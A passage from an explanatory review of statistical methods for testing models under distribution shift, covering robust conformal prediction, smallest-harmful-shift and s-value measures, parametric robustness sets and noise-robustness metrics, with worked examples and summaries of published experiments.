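The last column of the table follows from the rank rule of split conformal prediction, with the higher level in place of 1 − α. With 99 held-out cases and a chi-square radius of 0.05, the threshold is the 97th smallest score. At a radius of 0.5 it would be the 100th, which doesn't exist, so the set must include every outcome. More held-out cases solve that problem, but they don't help when a total variation radius exceeds α. More than 10% of cases could then have scores higher than any in the reference distribution, so no finite threshold guarantees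 90% coverage.

If the developer guesses the radius wrongly, coverage degrades gradually. Suppose there are many held-out cases and the threshold allows for a chi-square radius of 0.05. Without shift, coverage is 96.1%, so the sets are wider than necessary. If the true distance is 0.1, coverage is at least 87.5%, and at 0.5 it is at least 76.8%.

However, the method raises one threshold for all cases, so if only hard cases become more common, the sets for routine cases grow too. For example, if the score is the absolute error of a predicted journey time, every interval widens by the same number of minutes, even for trips that the model predicts well.

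### Estimating the radius from held-out data

Cauchois and colleagues also propose a way to choose the radius, by searching the held-out data for regions where coverage is poor. They argue that future data may well differ from present data as much as parts of the present data differ from the whole. And if a prediction set covers 90% of the cases in each of several groups, it covers 90% of any mixture of those groups. The search works as follows:

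1. Choose the smallest share of the data that a region may contain, such as one third.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of inputs. With two inputs, age and blood pressure, a direction might combine higher age with lower pressure. Line up the cases along it.
3. Among all slices of neighbouring cases that are large enough, find the one with the lowest coverage.
4. Repeat this for many directions, and raise the threshold until even the worst slice reaches the target coverage in, say, 95% of them.
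5. Find the radius whose worst-case quantile equals this threshold.

A faster version uses half of the data to fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the inputs. It then searches the other half only along the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, for example when the inputs are normally distributed and the noise in the outcome grows along a single direction. For other data, they consider it a reasonable heuristic.

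The resulting radius is easy to misread because the prediction sets can cover some shifts that lie far outside it. Suppose that in the two-group example the search finds the hard cases, and that covering 90% of them requires the 97th percentile of all scores. The corresponding chi-square radius is 0.07² / (2 × 0.97 × 0.03) = 0.084. A population made up entirely of hard cases is at a distance of 2 from the test's mix, but the prediction sets still cover 90% of it because the search fitted the threshold to it. The guarantee against every other kind of shift extends only to a distance of 0.084.

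The search also examines only slices of the held-out data, with their outcomes unchanged. It therefore can't find a kind of case that is absent from the data, or a change in the outcomes themselves, such as a new definition of sepsis. It also misses groups smaller than the minimum share and groups that no slice along the inputs can isolate. The ball around the reference distribution gives some protection against these shifts, but its radius reflects only the weak regions that the search found. If a model errs equally often throughout one hospital's records, the radius will be small even if the next hospital is very different.

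Small samples can cause the opposite error. Among thousands of slices, some will have poor coverage by chance, and the search will raise the threshold to correct for them.

### The experiments of 2020

Cauchois and colleagues first experimented with nine public regression datasets. They fitted a model to one third of each dataset, held out another third, and reweighted the last third along the direction in which the inputs vary most. This reweighting is a pure covariate shift. The standard 95% intervals often covered too few cases, even when the reweighting was mild.

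With a fixed chi-square radius of 0.01, the robust intervals had average coverage above 95% on five datasets where the standard ones fell short. The paper lists shifts larger than the radius for all five, from 0.02 to 0.05 on four and 3.65 on the fifth. The guarantee doesn't apply to shifts this large, so the intervals kept their coverage because the shifts were not the most harmful ones possible at those distances.

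The more realistic tests used photographs. Other researchers had collected new test images for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by carefully following the original procedures, but published models were clearly less accurate on the new images. Cauchois and colleagues trained an image classifier on 70% of the original data, computed thresholds on the rest, and measured coverage on the new images.

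Standard prediction sets covered 88% of the true labels on the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet images (ImageNetV2) instead of 90%. Nobody had intended any shift, but drops this large imply a chi-square distance between the old and new score distributions of at least 0.052 for CIFAR-10 and 0.056 for ImageNet.

The robust sets covered more of the true labels on both, and on a new version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This held for all three ways of estimating the radius: random directions, regression, and a classifier that separates high scores from low ones. The paper describes the robust sets as not substantially larger than the standard ones, but it shows their coverage and size only in plots. The search assumes that the new images differ from the old ones along a single straight direction, which probably isn't true, so the agreement between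 the three ways is encouraging. But all the new images came from deliberate attempts to reproduce the old data, and few users can expect their deployment data to be that close to their reference data.

### Separating two kinds of shift

A single radius for the whole distribution makes no use of what users often know about their inputs. A hospital about to adopt a model, for example, can already see its patients' ages and test results, although it doesn't yet know their outcomes. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore estimate how the inputs have changed and reweight the held-out scores accordingly. The radius ρ then limits only the change in outcomes for a given input, which nobody can observe in advance. The threshold is the same worst-case level as before, applied to the reweighted scores.

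If the outcomes given the inputs don't change, ρ is zero and only the reweighting remains. If the inputs don't change, the method is the one Cauchois and colleagues use.

The separation can make the sets much smaller. In the two-group example, a joint chi-square radius must be 0.28 to allow for an even mix, which requires a threshold at the 98.6th percentile. If, as before, the 97th percentile covers 90% of hard cases and therefore 98.75% of routine ones, it covers about 94% of an even mix, so a threshold below the 97th percentile is enough for 90% coverage. A developer who knows the new mix can find that threshold by reweighting, then raise it to allow for whatever change in outcomes seems plausible.

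The input shift can be of any size, but every kind of input in deployment must also occur in the reference distribution. Errors in the estimated weights reduce coverage, especially at a larger radius. If the weights are wrong by 0.1 on average, the guarantee for a 90% set falls by up to 5 percentage points when ρ is zero, and by up to about 9 points at a chi-square radius of 0.05. Accurate weights are hard to get when there are many inputs, so Ai and Ren offer a second version of their method. Its loss of coverage depends on the error in the weights multiplied by the error in another estimated quantity, so the loss stays small if either estimate is accurate. They report that their methods were more robust and efficient than earlier ones in simulations and three applications.

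The radius for outcomes still has to come from somewhere else, because unlabelled data from the new hospital don't reveal it.

### Lévy–Prokhorov shifts

Aolaritei and colleagues use their Lévy–Prokhorov balls for shifts that reweighting can't produce, such as blurred images when the reference images are all sharp. They show that this kind of shift in the data leads to the same kind of shift in the scores. Suppose that small movements change each score by at most ε, and that at most a share ρ of the cases change without limit. For any number t, the share of new scores at or below t + ε is then at least the share of old scores at or below t, minus ρ. The threshold therefore needs two corrections:

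threshold = quantile of the scores at level 1 − α + ρ, plus ε

With n held-out cases, the level must also increase by (2 + ρ − α)/n. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.02 and there are 99 held-out journey times. The level is 0.92 + 1.92/99 = 0.939, so the threshold is the 94th smallest error plus ε. If that error is 14 minutes and roadworks can add up to 3 minutes to any error, then ε is 3 minutes and the threshold is 17 minutes. A predicted journey of 40 minutes then gets an interval from 23 to 57 minutes, compared with 28 to 52 before.

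The ε correction covers small, widespread changes, such as roadworks that delay everyone slightly, and the ρ correction covers rare, large ones, such as an accident that blocks a road for hours. If ρ is larger than α, the set must include every outcome, as with total variation.

### Raising the level or adding to the value

The comparison that Long and colleagues published in August 2026 centres on these two corrections. Conformal prediction moves the threshold to a higher rank among the observed scores. Their Wasserstein method keeps the rank and adds a fixed amount r to the score at that rank. It uses a strict version of the Wasserstein distance, in which r limits how far each case can move, not just the average movement. No quantile can then move by more than r, so adding r to the threshold is enough.

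The difference between raising the level and adding a fixed margin to the threshold matters most when large scores are rare and far apart. Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 12 minutes. The 96th might be 14 minutes or 45, depending on a few unusual trips, whereas adding 3 minutes to the 90th gives 15 in both cases. A small increase in the level raises the threshold by roughly that increase divided by the density of scores near the threshold, so the same increase has a larger effect where scores are sparse.

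Long and colleagues first use both methods against sampling error alone, with no shift. They aim for a calibration-conditional guarantee, which is stricter than average coverage. Here it requires at least 90% coverage in all but a fraction γ of the possible draws of held-out cases. The simplest conformal way to achieve this is to raise the level by √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)), where n is the number of held-out cases. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the level rises by 3.4 percentage points, so the threshold moves from the 90th percentile to the 93.4th.

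The stricter guarantee needs more data. For 90% coverage in 95% of draws, the simple formula needs at least 170 held-out cases to give a finite threshold, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution needs 29. For 99% coverage, the formula needs 15,178 cases and the exact calculation needs 299.

Adding a fixed amount always gives a finite threshold, but it is difficult to justify any particular amount. Long and colleagues give a formula for an r that guarantees the result:

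r = (1/m) × √(ln(2/γ)/(2n))

Here m is the lowest density of the scores anywhere in their range. Users rarely know m, and it is zero when the scores are unbounded. In practice they choose r by trial and error and lose the guarantee. Even when m is known, the r it gives is larger than the correction conformal prediction makes in large samples, because r depends on the lowest density, while the conformal correction depends only on the density near the threshold.

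In simulations with 1,000 cases from five known distributions, the conformal threshold was 4% to 22% above the true quantile and the Wasserstein threshold was 3% to 10% above it. This comparison overstates the Wasserstein method's advantage, because the conformal thresholds came from the simple formula, which is the loosest of the three conformal formulas at that sample size, and the Wasserstein thresholds used amounts that reach the guarantee in simulations where the true distribution is known.

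### Results without a shift

Long and colleagues then tested the methods on three practical tasks, each with 1,000 held-out cases, a target of 90% coverage and 1,000 random draws. Standard conformal sets averaged 90.1% coverage on all three tasks but reached 90% in only 54.7% of draws for images, 55.7% for exam questions and 55.4% for vehicle trajectories. We should expect this from a guarantee of average coverage, since a threshold aimed at exactly 90% is about as likely to end up too low as too high.

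The exam questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose the right option 71.7% of the time. Standard sets contained 1.76 options on average. With the simple correction, they contained 2.04 and reached 90% coverage in every draw. With the exact correction, they contained 1.84 and reached 90% coverage in 89.1% of draws, close to the intended 90% of draws.

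Adding a fixed amount to the threshold worked less well here, because the simple classifier score can't exceed 1 and many scores are close to 1. Adding just 0.003 reached the target in 95.5% of draws. But in 16% of draws it pushed the threshold past 1, so every set included all four options, which guaranteed that the right answer was in the set but gave the user no information.

The held-out questions and the test questions came from the same pool, so this experiment measures protection against sampling error only. It does not show what happens when a language model is given a new kind of question.

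### Results under shift

Long and colleagues computed thresholds on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested them on versions with added noise, motion blur or fog, each at five levels of severity. Standard sets fell short of their target coverage even at the lowest severity. With noise, their coverage was 87% at that level and 50% at the highest. They almost never met the stricter guarantee under any kind of corruption.

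The most reliable method combined the Lévy–Prokhorov corrections with the conformal correction for sampling error. For ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, its threshold is the 95.4th percentile of the clean scores plus 0.002. The method met the stricter guarantee at severities 1 and 2 for all three kinds of corruption, but fell increasingly short of it at higher severities.

For trajectories, a simple model predicted each vehicle's position after six seconds, assuming constant speed and direction. The score was the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions, so each prediction set was a circle. Long and colleagues set the thresholds on vehicles driving straight and tested them on vehicles that turned. The 90th percentile of the error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, and the coverage of the standard circles fell to 66.9%.

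| Method | Mild motion blur: draws with at least 90% coverage | Median labels per set, out of 1,000 | Turning vehicles: draws with at least 90% coverage | Average circle radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Small movements only, with conformal sampling correction | 100% | 4.4 | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, average guarantee only | 74.5% | 2.5 | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
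| Lévy–Prokhorov, with conformal sampling correction | 100% | 6.8 | 100% | 36.7 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, with a fixed amount added for sampling error | 98.0% | 10.7 | 99.9% | 33.1 m |

The third method met its guarantee, with average coverage just above 90% on both tasks, but a particular user still had a substantial chance of a bad threshold. The last method worked well for trajectories, where the prediction set is a circle that can always be made slightly larger, but on blurred images its set included all 1,000 labels in 34% of draws.

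Reliable coverage required larger prediction sets. On the mildly blurred images, the fourth method covered 96% of the true labels when the target was 90%, but its sets contained nearly four times as many labels as the standard sets. For turning vehicles, a circle with a radius of 29.7 metres would have been enough, and one with a radius of 36.7 metres has about 53% more area.

All these methods require the user to set limits on the shift. For the images, Long and colleagues chose ε and ρ so that the third method would reach 90% average coverage at severity 1. The good results at that severity are partly due to this choice, so a new user should expect worse, and severity 2 is a fairer test. The same limits are too small at higher severities, but larger limits would also make the sets for clean images larger.

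The trajectory experiment also shows how coverage can hold when the assumption behind it is false. The second method assumes that no score moves by more than 8 metres, but the 90th percentile rose by 9.5 metres. Its circles were still large enough because the correction for sampling error added almost 3 metres. With 100,000 held-out cases, the correction would have been much smaller, and the circles would probably have covered fewer than 90% of the turning vehicles.

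The right limits are hard to judge from how different two settings look. When Long and colleagues set thresholds in Boston and tested them in Singapore, the 90th percentile of the error fell only from 23.9 to 23.7 metres, because the simple model's errors depend on how vehicles move and not on the city. Vehicles can switch from driving straight to turning on a single street, and one could not learn from records of straight driving how much larger the errors become in a turn. Long and colleagues leave open how to estimate the limits from data and account for the error in that estimate.

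## The smallest shift that would change a test's verdict

The methods so far start from a limit on the shift, and their guarantees are only as good as that limit. An analyst can instead start from the result that would be unacceptable and look for the smallest shift that produces it:

smallest harmful shift = inf of D(G, F) over all distributions G with E_G[loss] ≥ limit

Here D is a divergence, and inf denotes the infimum, the counterpart of the supremum for minimums. Worst-case risk rises with the radius, so we can use the earlier curve in reverse to find the radius for a given risk.

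Namkoong and colleagues prefer to set a tolerable error rate or financial loss and find the smallest shift that would exceed it, because people can choose that limit from experience but have little feeling for the size of a divergence. They compare this approach to an argument about smoking. An unrecorded trait, such as a hormone, might in theory make people both smoke and get lung cancer, but its effect would have to be unrealistically strong to explain the data. The calculation showed how strong the effect had to be, and people had to judge whether such a hormone was likely to exist. An analyst who finds the smallest harmful shift must similarly judge whether that shift is likely to occur.

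### A limit of 10% errors

Suppose the developer in the two-group example considers the classifier fit for use if its error rate stays below 10%. It passes the test with 5.6%. If errors may become more common within each group, the analyst can set the chi-square formula for the worst case, mean + √(2ρ · variance), equal to the limit and solve for ρ:

ρ = (limit − mean)² / (2 × variance) = 0.044² / (2 × 0.0529) = 0.018

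In the shifted distribution, each error is about 1.8 times as common as in the test. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the same shift is 0.015.

If only the mix of cases can change, the error rate is 2% plus 18% times the share of hard cases. It reaches 10% when that share rises from 20% to 44%, a chi-square shift of 0.187. A user can compare 44% with local records, but 0.018 means little to most people.

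The choice between the two calculations can also change which model looks safer. The alternative classifier from the discussion of training had error rates of 5% on routine cases and 11% on hard ones.

| | Original classifier | Alternative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the test | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Smallest harmful chi-square shift, cases reweighted freely | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Smallest harmful chi-square shift, only the mix changes | 0.187 | 1.25 |
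| Share of hard cases at which errors reach 10% | 44% | 83% |

The original classifier looks more stable when reweighting is unrestricted. When every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, though, the result depends only on the overall error rate, so it always ranks models in the same order as the ordinary test. The developer learns something new about the two classifiers from the calculation only when it restricts what can shift.

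The answer also has sampling error. If the error rate on routine cases is exactly 2% and the rate on hard cases is within its 95% interval (14.5% to 25.5%), the share of hard cases that brings the overall error rate to 10% could be anywhere from 34% to 64%.

### The s-value

Many studies end with a direction rather than a rate, such as whether a treatment helps or harms. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure how small a shift could erase such a conclusion. For a parameter that is positive or negative under the reference distribution F, they define

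s = highest value of e^(−KL(G, F)) over all G under which the parameter is zero

A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to bring the parameter to zero, and a value near 0 means that the sign is stable. If the parameter is the mean of some quantity Z, the search over distributions reduces to a search over one number:

s = lowest value of E_F[e^(λZ)] over all λ

The analyst estimates s by replacing the expectation with the average over the data. If Z is always positive, s is 0, because no reweighting of positive numbers has a mean of zero.

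For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, s equals e^(−μ²/(2σ²)). Suppose blood pressure falls by an average of 1 point after a treatment, with a standard deviation of 10 points between patients. In a study of 10,000 patients, the standard error is 0.1, so the fall is ten standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet s is e^(−0.005), or about 0.995. A slightly different mix of patients could show no average fall, and studying more patients would not change that.

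Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values of s above 0.6 as a warning. They base this threshold on experience and add that it should depend on how much settings are likely to differ. For a normal distribution, s is 0.6 when the mean is about one standard deviation from zero. In the two-group example, with "error rate minus 10%" as the parameter, s is 0.985 with free reweighting and 0.86 if only the mix changes. To bring the second figure down to 0.6, the classifier would have to stay within the limit until hard cases made up about 67% of the total, which is a severe requirement for a user who expects a mix close to the test's.

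Anscombe's quartet illustrates the measure. These four small datasets from 1973 look very different when plotted but have the same regression slope, 0.5, and the same p-value, 0.002. The s-values of their slopes are, in order, 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The second dataset follows a curve, so the slope of a straight line fitted to it depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

The s-value of zero for the fourth dataset is misleading. Ten of its eleven points have the same x-value, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. That point is higher than all the others, so no reweighting can make the slope negative. But a low s-value doesn't protect against errors in the data, and if that point was recorded wrongly, the true slope could have either sign.

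For regression coefficients and other parameters that aren't simple averages, the search for the smallest shift can also stop at one that is only a local minimum, which makes the conclusion look more stable than it is.

### Estimating stability when large losses are rare

The measure that Namkoong and colleagues propose is the smallest Kullback–Leibler shift that raises the average loss to a limit y:

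I = highest value of λy − log E_F[e^(λ · loss)] over all λ

If the parameter in the s-value is the average loss minus y, then s = e^(−I), so the two measures carry the same information. Namkoong and colleagues add an analysis of how much data the estimate needs.

The worst problem is with heavy-tailed losses, whose worst-case risk is infinite over any Kullback–Leibler ball, however small. The true value of I is then zero for every limit, but its sample estimate is positive for any limit above the sample mean, so the system looks more stable than it is.

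Accurate estimation can require many samples even with lighter tails. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the limit on the mean loss is 4. The smallest harmful shift turns this into an exponential distribution with a mean of 4, in which 17% of losses exceed 7. A sample of 1,000 from the reference distribution contains about one loss above 7 on average, so the estimate depends on a few extreme observations.

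Namkoong and colleagues prove how this affects accuracy for distributions whose tails resemble the exponential. When the limit is low, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. In the exponential case, the error shrinks more slowly once the limit exceeds roughly twice the mean. At four times the mean, it shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many cases instead of 4. Apart from logarithmic factors, no other estimator can do better across all these distributions.

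Within this family, a lighter tail makes estimation harder if the limit stays the same, because the sample contains fewer losses near the limit. If the analyst doesn't know how fast the tail falls, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/log n. At that rate, going from a thousand cases to a million only halves it. These problems don't arise for error rates, because no single loss exceeds 1.

The measure showed a risk in the 2015 healthcare models, mentioned at the start, that their test accuracy didn't. The models used 396 facts about low-income Americans to predict whether a person had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. Namkoong and colleagues let only ten core variables shift, such as employment, health status and enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They trained another model to estimate each classifier's error rate from these variables, and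 set the limit at an error rate of about 44%, roughly three times the test error.

| Model | Error rate on 2015 test data | Smallest harmful Kullback–Leibler shift |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

Of the three models, LightGBM had the lowest error and the lowest stability, and only its performance fell substantially on data from later years. It relied too much on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. But the sizes of the differences in stability were a poor guide to later performance. The random forest's stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet in later years it did about as well as logistic regression.

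### Corrupted and reweighted data together

Reweighting can't represent a misrecorded point or a blurred image. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, therefore allow each case to move as well as to change its weight, and put a price on both:

cost = average of [θ₁ × w × d + θ₂ × (w log w − w + 1)]

Here w is the case's new weight, with an average of 1, and d is the squared distance that its inputs move. The outcomes stay fixed. The criterion is the lowest cost at which the weighted average loss reaches the limit. If θ₁ is infinite, no case can move, and the result is equivalent to the stability measure and the s-value. If θ₂ is infinite, cases can move but their weights can't change.

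In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 test cases were correct but would become errors if they moved by 0.1. With both penalty factors set to 1, moving them adds 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004 to the size of the shift and raises the error rate from 5.6% to 9.6%. A little reweighting then raises the error rate enough to change the verdict, for a total shift of about 0.0005. Reweighting alone would take a shift of 0.015, so allowing movement reveals a weakness that the other measures miss. But as with a Wasserstein radius, the result depends on the units. If the developer recorded the inputs in units ten times smaller, the same movement would add 0.04, and reweighting alone would give the smaller shift. This criterion needs no radius, but the user has to decide how much movement is as serious as a given amount of reweighting.

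To compute the criterion, Blanchet and colleagues again turn the search over distributions into a search over one number, h. For each value of h, they find the position for each case that makes h × loss − θ₁ × d as large as possible. If the loss is 0 or 1, they need only the distance from each case to the nearest input that the model would get wrong. For neural networks, they search for the worst movement in small steps, and if the search misses it, the model looks more stable than it is.

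In one experiment, researchers trained small neural networks on census data from 2,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, and evaluated them on another 2,000. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, gave the most stable model when the measure of shift lightly penalized changes to data values. A method that puts more weight on cases with high losses did best when the measure lightly penalized reweighting the cases. Both methods gave more stable models than ordinary training, but neither was best against both kinds of change, so a developer needs to know which kind to expect.

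### Variable-specific shifts and the next data to collect

A developer can't tell what to fix from a single s-value for the whole distribution. In the directional version, only the distribution of chosen variables E can change, while the distribution of everything else given E stays fixed. To compute it for a mean, the analyst replaces each case's value of Z with the average of Z among cases with the same E. The two-group calculation did this when it replaced each case's loss with its group's average.

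In Anscombe's first dataset, where the points scatter around a straight line, the s-value falls from 0.465 to 0 if only x can shift. In the second, the points lie almost exactly on a curve, so the instability comes entirely from x and the s-value stays at 0.63.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler use these directional values to decide what to measure in a new place:

1. Find the variables whose shifts most easily change the conclusion.
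2. Collect the averages of those variables in the new place. Individual records aren't necessary.
3. Reweight the old data as little as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that they match these averages.
4. Compute the result again from the reweighted data.

One application of this method used data from an American job programme from the 1970s that randomly assigned 722 people to training or a control group. The estimated effect on yearly earnings was 820 dollars, with a standard error of 492, and it was most sensitive to shifts in age, education and earlier earnings. When the participants were divided into two groups with different backgrounds, the estimated effect was a gain of 1,637 dollars in one and a loss of 848 in the other, with standard errors of about 660. The difference between the two estimates is more than two and a half times its own standard error, so it probably isn't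 all chance.

The test of the method used data mostly from the group with the loss, plus 5% to 30% of the other group. Matching the three averages brought the estimate closer to the effect among the remaining people. The method needs some overlap between the groups, however. In a similar experiment with 1,599 red wines and only 1% of 4,898 white wines, reweighting hardly improved one of the two coefficients studied.

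Blanchet and colleagues have a version that allows only one feature to move. In the income models, an indicator for American Indian ancestry was among the most sensitive features. When they checked the neural network's accuracy by race, they found that it fell from 82% to 72% for the worst-served group. Adversarial training on that one indicator raised this group's accuracy more than the same training on all racial features did. The feature analysis led them to a real weakness, although the definition lets a yes-or-no indicator take impossible values between yes and no.

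### Changing one decision in a fixed population

If one variable is the likely source of trouble, an analyst may want to know how high the risk could get when only that variable changes. This is the forward question again, with a much narrower set of distributions. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, consider hospitals where the patients are similar but doctors order laboratory tests at different rates. A model trained at one hospital may use a test order itself as a sign of illness.

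The user divides the variables into those that keep their distribution (Z), those that may change given Z (W), and the rest, which keep their probabilities given Z and W. The user also chooses a share q of the population. The method then selects, at every value of Z, the fraction q of cases with the highest expected loss given W and Z:

worst-case risk = average over Z of [average of the worst fraction q of expected losses at that Z]

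This applies the earlier worst-subpopulation formula separately at each value of Z, so the selected patients have the same mix of ages and illnesses as the whole population.

The estimate needs two more models, one for the expected loss and one for the cutoff that separates the worst fraction. Such models often improve slowly as data is added and have systematic errors. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit them on one part of the data, apply them to another, and use the actual losses there to correct the estimate. Under certain conditions, the estimate's error then shrinks as 1/√n and ordinary confidence intervals are valid.

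One study trained a sepsis model on records from one hospital, which covered 278,947 emergency visits in all, and tested it on 10,000 held-out patients. The test let the ordering of lab tests change while the distribution of demographics and sepsis status stayed fixed. The hospital ordered tests for 11% of patients, and a second hospital with similar patients ordered them for 23%. In the worst 39% of the held-out sample, the ordering rate was also 23%. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that 39% and well within its 95% interval.

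This is encouraging, but a worst case only has to be at least as bad as the real result. The close match means either that the second hospital's ordering pattern was close to the most harmful one possible, or that other differences between the hospitals also reduced accuracy. Accuracy is also a weak measure for sepsis because only 2.1% of patients had it, so a model that never predicts sepsis is right about 98% of the time.

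The share q is hard to choose. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a simulation in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If q is below 27%, the method can select only tested patients from the healthy group and only untested patients from the sick group, so the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

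### Parametric robustness sets

Thams and colleagues avoid such cases by describing the change with a few parameters that the user can limit. For a yes-or-no variable, they add a number δ to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

log-odds after the shift = log-odds before + δ

A δ of 0 changes nothing, while a δ of 1 raises the testing rate for healthy patients in the simulation from 27% to 50%. The user can give sick and healthy patients separate values of δ, shift several variables at once, and limit the overall size of the changes.

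In principle, one can reweight the data for each δ and search for the worst. But a few cases can get enormous weights, which makes the estimates noisy, and the search can get stuck. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk near δ = 0 with a quadratic curve:

risk at δ ≈ risk at 0 + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

The slope and curvature are both covariances that one can estimate from the reference data without reweighting. For a simple shift in one variable, the slope is the covariance between the loss and that variable, and the curvature is the covariance between the loss and the variable's squared deviation from its mean. If the variable depends on others, one computes each covariance conditional on them and then averages. When the shift has several parameters, fast algorithms can find the quadratic's maximum within the limit.

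In the two-group example, the slope is 0.18 × 0.16 = 0.0288 and the curvature is 0.0173. For an even mix (δ = 1.39), the approximation gives 5.6% + 4.0% + 1.7% = 11.3%, close to the true 11%. At δ = 3, hard cases make up 83% and the true error rate is 17%, but the approximation gives 22%, more than the classifier's error rate on hard cases alone. The method is therefore suitable only for fairly small shifts.

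Thams and colleagues checked the worst shifts their method finds on artificial photographs of faces, because they could generate new images after any shift. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the images, then let the links between attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick change through 31 parameters, whose overall size was limited to 2. They repeated the search on 100 samples.

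| | Quadratic approximation | Direct reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Estimated accuracy under the worst shift found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| True accuracy under that shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Average search time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The quadratic approximation found a more harmful shift than direct reweighting in 96% of the samples. Direct reweighting estimated a larger loss of accuracy for the milder shift it found, probably because its search favoured shifts where noise exaggerated the loss. In a typical shift found by the quadratic approximation, baldness among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lipstick among young women fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. A developer can judge whether such changes are realistic. The classifier is an old design, so its accuracy matters less than the comparison between the two searches.

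The method covers only recorded attributes, and for continuous variables it also requires a suitable family of distributions, such as the normal. Thams and colleagues warn that the result can be misleadingly optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important changes. For example, the chosen shifts would not include a new camera that alters every face in the same way.

### Comparing the shift found with past differences

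A reader can judge how large the smallest harmful shift is by measuring the differences between earlier sites or years on the same scale. If the difference between two sites is smaller than the smallest harmful shift, moving from one to the other can't have pushed the risk over the limit. A larger difference is inconclusive, because it may be in a harmless direction.

The smallest shift that would change a test's verdict must be compared with observed differences in the same variables. Two hospitals may have almost the same age distribution and still differ greatly in other ways, so a small difference in age is reassuring only about shifts in age. Similarly, testing rates of 11% and 23% at two similar hospitals give a sense of how much testing can change, but not how much the patients can.

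Suppose again that the share of hard cases at ten earlier sites ranged from 12% to 35%. The largest of these shifts is 0.07, well below the shift of 0.187 (44% hard cases) at which errors reach 10%. The classifier would therefore have stayed within the limit at all ten sites if its error rate in each group had been the same there.

That comparison uses the best estimate of the critical share, 44%, but the true value could be as low as 34%, which one of the ten sites already exceeds. If the error rate on hard cases stayed at 20%, testing another 800 of them would raise this lower limit to 39%, above the highest share at any of the ten sites.

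## Testing models when noise, wording or task mix is unknown

The ten earlier sites were informative because the developer knew to compare their shares of hard cases. Often nobody has a record of the relevant variable. The maker of a camera can't list every kind of noise its images will contain, and the developer of a language model doesn't know how people will phrase their questions or what they will ask about. Researchers then choose a set of possible changes, test a model on them, and report the lowest score or the spread of scores. The result is more useful if a real user could encounter the worst case in that set.

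### Three definitions of robustness to noise

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly, and noise then changes every colour value in the image by at most a fixed amount, called the budget. The image scores 1 for adversarial robustness if no noise within the budget changes the answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Its probabilistic robustness is the chance that random noise leaves the answer correct:

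probabilistic robustness = P(answer for image + ε is correct), where the noise ε has the distribution ω

The score for a whole test is the average over its images.

To calculate probabilistic robustness, the tester has to know ω. Most assume Gaussian or uniform noise, though few have evidence that their users' cameras produce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead take the lowest value over a set 𝒜 of noise distributions that stay within the budget:

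non-parametric probabilistic robustness = inf of P(answer for image + ε is correct) over all ω in 𝒜

This is 1 minus a worst-case error rate. The images stay the same, and only the distribution of the noise can shift.

The new metric lies between adversarial robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness under any noise distribution ω in the set. Suppose 1% of the noise patterns within the budget, by volume, make the classifier wrong about an image. Adversarial robustness is 0, and probabilistic robustness under uniform noise is 99%. If the set consists of all distributions that are nowhere more than ten times as dense as the uniform one, the worst of them makes the harmful patterns ten times as common, and the new metric is 90%. If the set contains every distribution, the worst one always produces the same harmful pattern, and the metric is 0. The new metric therefore equals adversarial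 robustness when the set is unrestricted, and any higher value depends on which noise distributions the tester has ruled out.

### The Gaussian-mixture estimator

Nobody can search through all noise distributions, so Wang and colleagues search among Gaussian mixtures. A mixture combines several normal distributions, each with its own weight, mean and covariance. Even this is a large search. A small image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so a single covariance matrix would have more than 9 million entries. The estimator therefore creates noise as a smaller pattern and enlarges it:

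1. Keep the classifier fixed and take the training images that it labels correctly.
2. Train a small neural network to output the weights, means and covariances of a mixture with 3, 7 or 12 components. Depending on the version, these may vary with the image, with its true label, with both or with neither.
3. Draw a noise pattern from the mixture. Normally this means picking one component at random, but an all-or-nothing choice gives the training procedure no gradient to follow. The method instead blends draws from all the components, using random weights that get closer to a single choice as training goes on.
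4. Enlarge the pattern to the size of the image by interpolation, and compress its values so that they stay within the budget.
5. Add the noise to the image and measure how far the score of the true label exceeds that of the best wrong label. Adjust the small network to reduce this lead.
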